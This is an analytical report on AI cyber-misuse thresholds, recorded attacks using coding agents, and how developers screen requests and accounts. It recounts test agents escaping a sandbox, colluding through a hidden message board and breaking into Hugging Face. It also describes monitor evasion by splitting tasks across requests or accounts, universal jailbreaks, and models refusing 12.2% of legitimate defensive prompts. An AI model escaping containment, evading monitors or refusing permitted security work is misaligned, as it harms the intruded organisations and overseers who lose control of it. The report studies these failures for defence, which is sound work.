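Some of this wording is out of date. Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its policy, though it still reported Claude Opus 4.8's cyber tests separately. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, announced version 3.1 of its framework, which adds a new type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little external accountability. OpenAI still uses its two levels from April 2025.

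The thresholds differ most in how much they leave to judgement. Magic, a company that builds coding models, gives figures that could in principle be checked. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 requires an estimate of additional expected harm, which makes it closer to a risk threshold than a capability threshold. At the time of METR's survey, xAI was still looking for critical steps in cyberattacks that it could block, as it already did for biological and chemical weapons.

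OpenAI has also described its High level in different ways. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes a model as High if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The formal definition in OpenAI's framework covers models that *automate* operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A model that made a skilled team twice as fast but could do little alone might therefore meet the December description but not the formal definition.

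AI Lab Watch had criticised the framework on this point, warning that AI might give human attackers a massive boost before it automated their work. It also said that the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Less than 18 months after publishing that threshold, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it.

### Two shared scenarios and a missing attacker

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus around two scenarios. In one, a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. In the other, an AI system completes an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

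Forum members agree less closely on non-experts than the Forum suggests. Of the six members with thresholds in the January table, only Amazon and Microsoft specify an attacker's skill level. The others mostly describe what the model can do or what harm results, without specifying who is using it.

Developers have good reason to worry about non-experts, because they far outnumber experts and many are held back by a lack of skill. But there is little evidence about how much models help them. The Forum's appendix, which is an incomplete list, includes more than 40 public evaluations of offensive cyber skill. Only two, both from 2024, include a trial of how much a model helps people. Most developers have to infer how much a model would help a beginner from what it can do alone.

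Autonomous attack is easier to test, because an evaluator can put a model in a simulated network and watch what it does. The Forum considers it especially dangerous because an autonomous system could attack many targets at once, without being limited by the skill and availability of human operators. Autonomy would also remove the main obstacle in the hospital scenario, which was that five people could not cover forty networks.

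As models improve, the two scenarios start to overlap. When AISI told GPT-6 Astra only to gain control of one area of a simulated company, the model worked out the steps itself. A beginner with unrestricted access to such a model could give the same instruction without understanding the steps, so the model's autonomy would provide the uplift. The beginner would still have to obtain access, choose a victim and profit from the result, so the scenarios remain partly distinct, but the same models may soon reach the separate thresholds for both.

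Lawmakers also differ on whether to cover both criminals who get help from a model and models that act on their own. In the passages that METR quotes, California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes expert-level assistance with biological weapons, but its clause on cyberattacks covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so that clause would not apply to a criminal whom a model had guided step by step. The European Union's Code of Practice covers both cases, since it mentions lower barriers for malicious actors as well as automation.

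Expert, state-backed groups fit neither scenario well. They already have the skills a beginner lacks, and they may prefer to direct a model themselves rather than let it run alone. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally set no thresholds for how such groups might use AI, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. It suggests they could be less of a concern because they may gain less from the tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms.

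The first reason has some force, because a group with its own exploits does not need a model to find easy ones. But Rodriguez and colleagues based their estimate of which attacks were likely on Google's analysis of how known state-linked and other advanced groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. Those groups evidently saw some value in AI even when the models were weak. Intelligence services are also short of skilled staff, and a model that did the routine work would let the same team pursue more targets. The appeal to norms is an even weaker basis for a safety policy, because many of these groups exist partly to spy on other countries' networks.

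The gap is smaller than the Forum's general statement implies. Microsoft's Critical level covers a well-resourced expert who uses a model to attack hardened targets, and OpenAI's description of long, adaptive campaigns fits state-backed groups better than it fits most criminals. A threshold for autonomous attack also gives some protection, because a model that can take over a hardened network alone would also be useful to an expert. But it would probably take effect only after experts had begun to gain from models that still needed their guidance. Magic's threshold, a tenfold cut in an expert's costs, is closer to what developers should measure. To apply it, a developer would have to time skilled attackers with and without the model, which is expensive and requires experts whom the developer can trust with the results.

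## What does recorded misuse say about the ranking?

People have used coding agents for serious cyberattacks, but the worst recorded cases do not match the scenarios described in most developers' thresholds. Most of the banned accounts Anthropic has studied used its models to prepare attacks, mainly by writing malware. State-backed spies and organised criminals carried out the most damaging operations, in which people chose the victims and agents did much of the intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents carried out an attack that no human had ordered, which a ranking of misuse scenarios does not cover.

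### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's automated safeguards and its investigators had found them. The researchers left out banned accounts whose activity they did not know in enough detail to classify.

The researchers summarised what each account had done, identified the methods, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The catalogue sorts behaviour into tactics, which are attackers' aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, avoiding detection is a tactic, and disguising a program's code is one technique for it. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

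| What the account used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware and other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | about 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Much of this is ordinary programming for a criminal purpose, as one would expect if coding skill carries over to attacking. Evasion comes first in the table, which gives some support to Rodriguez and colleagues' argument that evaluators neglect it. But the table shows only what attackers wanted help with, and a request for undetectable malware may well have produced malware that any scanner would catch.

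Four in five of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That fits the view that cyber-offence is the main misuse risk of a coding product, but the sample contains only cyber misuse, so it cannot show whether cyber misuse is more common than other kinds. The selection of accounts may also have inflated Claude Code's share, because an agent's session leaves a long trail of commands, which probably made these accounts easier to classify than accounts with a few chat messages.

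### Skill, orchestration and the risk score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat from the user, including intent and skill, up to 35 reflect how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 reflect actual or potential impact. They add these factors because they want an account with working malware to stand out before its user finds a victim. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, which would give an account with no known victim a score of zero. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

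The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Behaviour also changed modestly. Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while requests for help listing a system's user accounts, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%.

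Technical skill predicted the score poorly. The researchers removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used predicted it no better. The strongest marker was lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network. The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

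Guru and colleagues conclude from this that orchestration has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Orchestration here means building software around a model so that it links the stages of an attack by itself. Their main evidence is a single espionage campaign, GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

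The evidence supports the claim about skill better than the claim about orchestration. The study did not measure orchestration across the 832 accounts, because the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for it. The finding on lateral movement may partly result from the scoring method, since the researchers write that such activities carry the highest risk weight and describe no correction like the one they made for skill. The weak correlation with skill also needs some caution, because Claude graded each user's skill from prompts and tool use, and errors in those grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Building an orchestration system has also required skill in the past, although attackers can now download one.

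### GTG-1002

The campaign with the maximum score came closer than any other recorded case to an AI system carrying out a whole attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

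The operators built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. A few months later, OpenAI listed this kind of division among its remaining risks, calling it "mosaic decomposition".

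Within each target, the agents mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen logins and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen logins to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Overall, Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

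That estimate is the most disputable part of the account. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and does not explain how it counted a unit of work. A share of the work is also a doubtful measure of autonomy, because the few minutes of human effort included the decisions that everything else depended on. The model also made mistakes that people had to catch. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, and Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic is the only source for the account, and its report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other security firms search their own records for the same group.

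Even on a sceptical reading, the campaign exposes a weakness in the thresholds. A well-resourced team directed a model that still needed supervision, and most frameworks leave out this case, which falls between a beginner using a model and a model acting alone. The attackers also relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, whereas nearly every developer treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign. The campaign took place in the same month that OpenAI judged its new coding model, GPT-5-Codex, to be below High in cybersecurity. The two companies' models may have differed in ability, but the timing suggests that skilled groups can benefit from a model well before it could run an operation alone.

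### Stronger cases in 2026

Several later operations did more documented damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical.

One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also reached some targets through the Wi-Fi systems of hotels where they stayed. Microsoft described that method in its own report in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for it.

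Criminals did comparable harm. Anthropic links several intruders to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One broke into a software provider and, through it, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the intruder also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies, and Anthropic reports that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

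A third operation comes closest to the zero-day scenario. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set up agents to study network equipment around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may have been false alarms, but the group had working exploits for several families of equipment. Anthropic nevertheless thinks commentators worry too much about exploits and too little about the speed and breadth that AI adds to every stage of an attack.

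The cyber operations in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The extra safeguards on the stronger models may work, or the attackers may not have needed those models. Either way, a developer that guarded only its most capable models would have missed all of these operations.

There is less evidence for the scenario in which a model turns a beginner into an expert. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. This is real uplift, but it is far from a sophisticated attack. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, a lone activist targeted European political parties in 2026. Neither case includes a measurement of what the person could have done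 without AI.

The reports of late 2026 come from outside the companies whose models the attackers used, or at least from more than one of those companies. In November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI agents to automate several stages of an intrusion. *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the bureau's statement that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. This is the clearest official support so far for the beginner scenario, though the statement describes what the tool makes possible, not how many beginners have succeeded with it.

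Google published its own findings the same month. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) reports that the company found an exposed server with a system of AI agents that studied software updates, worked out which flaws the updates fixed, built exploits for them and could launch those exploits without a human. Google called it the first such system it had seen an attacker use. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The exposed server is good evidence that someone built and ran the system, but weaker evidence of how many sites it broke into.

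Governments and security firms reported further cases:

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
- The security firm TrendAI analysed three campaigns, including one against targets in Japan that used 44 agents, as The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports.
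- India's cyber-response agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that misuse trusted business procedures to trigger payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). This is nearer to Meta's fraud scenario than to the hacking scenarios that dominate other frameworks.

These attacks changed mostly in pace. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, not necessarily using new methods. Google also found that the tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave traces that defenders can spot. This looks more like the danger behind OpenAI's High level, where the main worry is scale, than the danger behind its Critical level.

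### What the records leave out

Each developer sees only its own users. Anthropic can't see what a banned user does next with another company's model, and no developer can monitor a model that an attacker runs on his own hardware. The system on the server Google found used locally hosted models as well as other advanced ones. As open-weight models improve, the most careful attackers can switch to models that developers can't monitor, so recorded misuse may fall even as the danger grows.

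The records also include only people who were caught. Suppose 1,000 careless criminals and 50 careful ones use a model, and the developer catches 80% of the careless ones but only 20% of the careful ones. Its records would show 800 careless criminals and 10 careful ones, so the careful ones would make up about 1% of the records but almost 5% of the criminals. Google's catalogue of 12,000 attempts has the same bias.

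Early bans also distort the record. If Anthropic bans an account while its owner is still writing malware, that account is never used to move through a victim's network. This may partly explain why only 6.5% of accounts used the model for lateral movement.

Attackers hide further cases by using stolen access. ShinyHunters affiliates took AI access keys from their victims and used them to run attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The activity then appears under the name of the victim, a legitimate customer, who also pays for it.

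### Common crime or rare campaigns?

Writing and disguising malware is the most common misuse when cases are counted by account. But that count gives the intruder who took data from 200 organisations the same weight as someone who asked for help with a virus and never released it. Damage is a better measure for deciding where to put the strictest safeguards, and a small number of operations account for most of the damage in the published cases.

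These operations do not fit neatly into OpenAI's distinction between sustained campaigns and opportunistic abuse. Anthropic describes the ShinyHunters affiliates as opportunists who looked for whatever access they could find, but they did so much harm because breaching one software provider let them reach hundreds of its customers. The number of victims an attacker can reach from a single intrusion seems to predict the damage better than the attack's sophistication does. A developer that reserved its attention for sophisticated campaigns might have given these criminals a low priority.

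Common crime still belongs in the ranking because the two groups are becoming more alike. In the second half of Anthropic's study year, more users with low or moderate skill asked for help with live operations. Free tools such as ARTEX make such operations easier, so some of today's malware customers may be running many agents next year.

However, the records cannot confirm the top of the ranking, because none of these cases involved reported damage on the scale that OpenAI defines as severe harm. The records also cannot show whether cyber-offence outranks biology, since a biological attack could be the worst misuse of all and not appear in any record before it happened.

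### An attack that nobody ordered

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that its threat modelling had identified misuse as the "immediate and most important" risk at GPT-5.3-Codex's level of cyber capability, but in July its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. It had switched off the safeguards customers encounter to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. But the agents rarely gave up, and they looked for the answers elsewhere. They escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a shared software service, guessed that Hugging Face might host material about the test, and broke in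 to look for it. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

The agents also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated through an improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nearly all of it to the research model.

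OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. A threat model for misuse begins with a person who wants to do harm, so it has no obvious place for this case. OpenAI's own staff were in charge and had a legitimate purpose, and the attack arose because an agent persisted with a task it could not complete. Refusing bad requests, checking identities and banning accounts would have achieved little, because there was no malicious user. The danger came from the test itself, for which OpenAI had removed the safeguards to find out how much the models could help a criminal.

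OpenAI had partly anticipated this. In the same February document, it warned that strong cyber skills could remove a key obstacle for a model inclined to escape or sabotage research, provided the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model, but admitted that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy. It also narrowed its duties by clarifying that its framework would require safeguards for internal use of a model with a High cyber rating only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not prevent harm.

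The incident had a long prelude:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, stuck on a task that needs the internet, tries to break out through the shared software service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that service, and around this time an internal team notices disallowed access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it need not stop |
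| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |

The first escape attempt came three months after the February judgement, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the accusations, according to Khaama Press. Independent evidence on the company's decisions is limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but their agreement with the company covered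 only those three subjects.

The February judgement was still defensible for the model it described. GPT-5.3-Codex was weaker than the models of July, and human attackers have so far harmed many more organisations with AI than runaway tests have. But the judgement was a poor guide to what would happen next, because it ranked risks for one level of capability while OpenAI was already training more capable models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

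OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, and disabled ExploitGym. It now runs risky tests in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough for a model to escape. It has extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, where the incident began. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody can test this without repeating the conditions.

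The incident also changed OpenAI's view of human attackers. In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and predicts that criminals will deliberately build groups of agents like the one that formed by accident.

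## How are requests and accounts screened for the scenarios that matter most?

To screen for the scenarios they fear most, developers sort requests into risk classes and apply several controls, from model refusals to account bans. In a deliberately hard test for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's automatic monitor caught most of the dangerous replies but raised about three false alarms for each one it caught. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence against a user, so it makes sense to judge accounts by their behaviour over time. Attackers can still split a project into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts, and honest security professionals often set off alarms because their work resembles an attacker's.

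### Three classes of request

In its threat modelling, OpenAI gave higher priority to sustained campaigns than to brief, simple crimes. But a program that screens traffic works on messages and commands, and a campaign involves more than one message. OpenAI therefore wrote a taxonomy of cyber requests, which it uses to train the model, run its automatic monitor and choose accounts for human review. The examples in the table are invented.

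| Class | What it covers | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could also support an attack | Explain why this shop shows strangers' invoices | The model helps in full |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, automated vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, or offensive tools aimed at hardened systems | Scan ten thousand shops for the same flaw | The model may hold back details, and frequent users must verify their identity |
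| Harmful action | Unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing data or deploying malware | Copy the customer list from a rival's shop | The model refuses |

OpenAI is not fully consistent about how its model handles high-risk requests. It writes in one place that it trained the model to complete dual-use requests, and in another that the model gives the most helpful answer it can without the high-risk information. Logged-in users have the advanced capabilities by default, and only those who use them frequently must verify their identity. A programmer with an occasional high-risk question should therefore get at least partial help.

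In the hospital scenario, listing the software supplier's customers would be low-risk, searching its product for a new flaw would be high-risk, and locking the hospitals' records would be harmful. The high-risk class covers the group's first bottleneck, finding a flaw. No class fully covers the second, the shortage of people, because much of the work of getting through forty networks consists of repeating ordinary administrative commands many times.

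### What each layer is for

| Layer | What it does | Scenario or accident it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Makes the model refuse harmful actions | A beginner who openly asks for malware |
| Topic classifier | Quickly picks out exchanges about cybersecurity | None by itself, but it makes the slower monitor affordable |
| Reasoning monitor | Assigns each cyber exchange to a class and can block it | Someone who has talked the model out of its training |
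| Routing | Sends some high-risk traffic to a less capable model | An attacker who needs the newest model's skill |
| Account enforcement | Adds up warning signs and can end in a ban | A campaign made of many requests |
| Sandbox with the network off by default | Limits what the agent's commands can reach | Deleted files, leaked passwords, or hostile instructions on a web page |

OpenAI tested the safety training on real and synthetic requests, some harmless and some forbidden, in both chats and agent sessions. GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex. It followed the policy slightly less often than the general model GPT-5.2, but was more helpful with legitimate security work. Training alone can't settle the difficult cases, because the right answer often depends on context missing from the request.

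OpenAI set the topic classifier, a small, fast model, to catch at least 90% of cyber-related content. Anything it flags goes to the reasoning monitor, a slower model that reasons about the exchange before the user receives the reply. A violation triggers a response only if both models catch it. If the classifier caught exactly 90% of violations and the monitor caught 88.8% of those, together they would catch about 80%. The real share may be higher, because the most dangerous exchanges are probably also the most obviously about cybersecurity.

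OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, names GPT-5.2 as the model that receives rerouted traffic. With rerouting, unlike refusal, a programmer whom the monitor wrongly flags still gets an answer. It is less clear how much rerouting hinders an attacker. OpenAI ran eleven cyber-range scenarios on both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.2 passed seven while GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten. GPT-5.2 scored at least as well on Irregular's private challenges, but Irregular tested the two models in different set-ups. Rerouting probably made whole operations harder, but it may have done little to stop someone who wanted help with a single exploit.

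The sandbox mainly protects honest users. A malicious user can loosen its limits and, on his own machine, approve commands that run outside it, so OpenAI has to rely on the other layers to stop him.

### What the monitor's accuracy means in practice

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled. On users' prompts, the monitor caught 77.8% of violations (its *recall*), and 37.1% of its flags were correct (its *precision*). On the model's replies, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%.

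Out of 1,000 violating replies, the monitor would catch 888 and miss 112. Only 24.1% of its flags would be correct, so it would raise nearly 3,700 in total, about 2,800 of them false. OpenAI chose this balance deliberately, preferring to stop some harmless work rather than miss more dangerous exchanges.

OpenAI filled the test with difficult examples, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic. Some examples were *jailbreaks* (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were on the border between low and high risk. Most everyday requests are much easier to clear, but violations are also much rarer in everyday traffic, which raises the share of flags that are false.

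To see the size of this effect, suppose a service receives one million requests, 1,000 of them bad, and its monitor has the same recall of 88.8%. The monitor correctly flags 888 bad requests, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Of its 10,878 flags, 888 are correct, a precision of about 8%. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates.

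| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Bad requests caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 888 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 888 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 888 | 90% |

At 8% precision, a developer that banned users after one flag would ban mostly innocent people. If it sent every flag to a human reviewer, the reviewers would spend more than nine-tenths of their time checking harmless activity. OpenAI lists false alarms among its remaining risks because a large volume of them can delay the discovery of real attackers.

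### Why accounts are easier to judge than requests

Repeated flags are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. Suppose the million requests in the invented case come from 20,000 users who make 50 each, and 100 of these users are attackers who each make ten bad requests. The developer investigates an account only after five flags. If each harmless request independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, about one honest user in 7,000 reaches five flags, so the developer investigates about three honest users. It also investigates nearly all the attackers, because an attacker avoids investigation only if the monitor misses at least six of his ten bad requests. About 97% of the investigated accounts would belong to attackers.

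However, real false alarms cluster on people whose honest work looks dangerous, so they are not independent. Suppose 200 of the honest users are security professionals and the monitor wrongly flags a fifth of their requests, while the overall false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Nearly all the professionals would then reach five flags, and only about a third of the accounts under investigation would belong to attackers. That is still far better than 8%, but almost all the wrongly investigated accounts would belong to security professionals.

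When the reasoning monitor flags a session, OpenAI runs further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, has a person review it. Reviewers consider how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend. The company may then warn the user, restrict access to the advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. A drawback of judging accounts is that evidence takes time to accumulate. Someone who seeks help with a thousand break-ins is flagged many times, but a user who needs only one exploit may get it before a second flag.

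An account can also belong to a whole company, and if that company builds a product on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may share its access. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's current documentation for such customers, suspicious activity above a set threshold can lead OpenAI to temporarily suspend the entire organisation's access. If the company gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict only the person responsible. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less history to examine.

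In February 2026, a flagged account could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex until its owner verified their identity, even though most of the owner's work might be harmless. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. A developer can use both approaches by rerouting a single doubtful request, with little disruption to the user, and reserving bans for accounts with a long record of flags.

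### How well the monitor withstood attack

Before release, outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the reasoning monitor on earlier Codex models. In one campaign, they looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, and found six complete and fourteen partial ones in 1,375 hours. In the other, they looked for dangerous content that the monitor failed to flag, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster.

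The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak with only about ten hours of manual work. For 78% of a set of forbidden requests, the jailbreak succeeded at least once in up to 200 attempts. An attacker who needed close to 200 attempts would leave a long trail, so the result is less alarming for a service that monitors accounts over time than for one that checks each request separately. The institute later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 too, and Digital Watch reports that it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

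OpenAI nevertheless judged the risk of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex "sufficiently minimized". It argued that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, that users who found one would still face detection and enforcement, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The testers' results only partly support the first claim. A few hundred hours of work would discourage a casual attacker but not a criminal group that expected a large ransom, and a skilled team might need far less time.

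The argument from enforcement is incomplete because account reviews mostly begin with flags from the same monitor, so an attacker who reliably gets past it also leaves fewer signs for reviewers. Failed attempts can still expose the attacker, and OpenAI has investigators who follow other leads. Rapid repair helps only after someone reports or publishes the jailbreak, which an attacker has no reason to do.

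The decision to release GPT-5.3-Codex with these safeguards is easier to defend given the model's actual ability. It had failed every challenge in Irregular's test of multi-stage operations, so a jailbreak would probably have been less dangerous than the High label implies. The same safeguards would have been a much weaker justification for releasing a model like GPT-6 Astra.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

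Three academic papers from 2026 measure how well monitors detect harmful projects that an attacker has split into small steps. The results depend heavily on whether the monitor has access to all the steps.

Monitors do fairly well when the steps stay in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks, which earlier researchers had each split into three to thirteen requests, and on harmless counterparts. A language model played the agent and simulated the results of its actions. When allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, most of the monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones.

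The monitors were much worse at flagging attacks at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it completed the attack. Monitors that judged the agent's actions rather than the conversation's wording placed their first flag in that period in only 33–50% of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag at least stops the attack, but a monitor that reacts to preparation will probably also stop honest people whose work begins the same way.

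The high catch rates depend partly on allowing a false alarm in one of every ten harmless conversations, which is more than a real service could tolerate. Language models also wrote the conversations and labelled when the harm began. Most of the action-based monitors still flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request at once. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful, but for a developer that judges accounts, a refused request for malware is useful evidence about the user.

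Attackers can also spread the steps over several accounts, so that no single conversation contains the whole project. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for this case. It groups similar sessions from different accounts and, when a group accumulates enough suspicious material, passes the group to a language model that considers the sessions together. The researchers hid security-challenge tasks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests.

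| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping sessions | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping sessions | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helps, but its recall also drops as harmless traffic grows, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 wrongful refusals among the 27,200 harmless conversations in one of the simulated streams. Brown and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the grouping monitor caught some people trying to jailbreak a model, because they tend to reuse variants of the same attempt under different accounts.

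Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, were more pessimistic about stopping attackers whose accounts the service cannot connect. They found that none of the ten defences they tested reliably stopped such attacks while refusing no more than 1% of similar harmless requests. They conclude that a defender needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for opening new accounts. A better classifier would not remove this limit, since honest users make the same individual requests. This is one of the better arguments for identity checks, although criminals can sometimes pass them.

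### Defenders turned away

The opposite error is to refuse someone who is trying to protect a system. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured it with 2,390 real prompts from an American student competition, in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rates varied widely by task:

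| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

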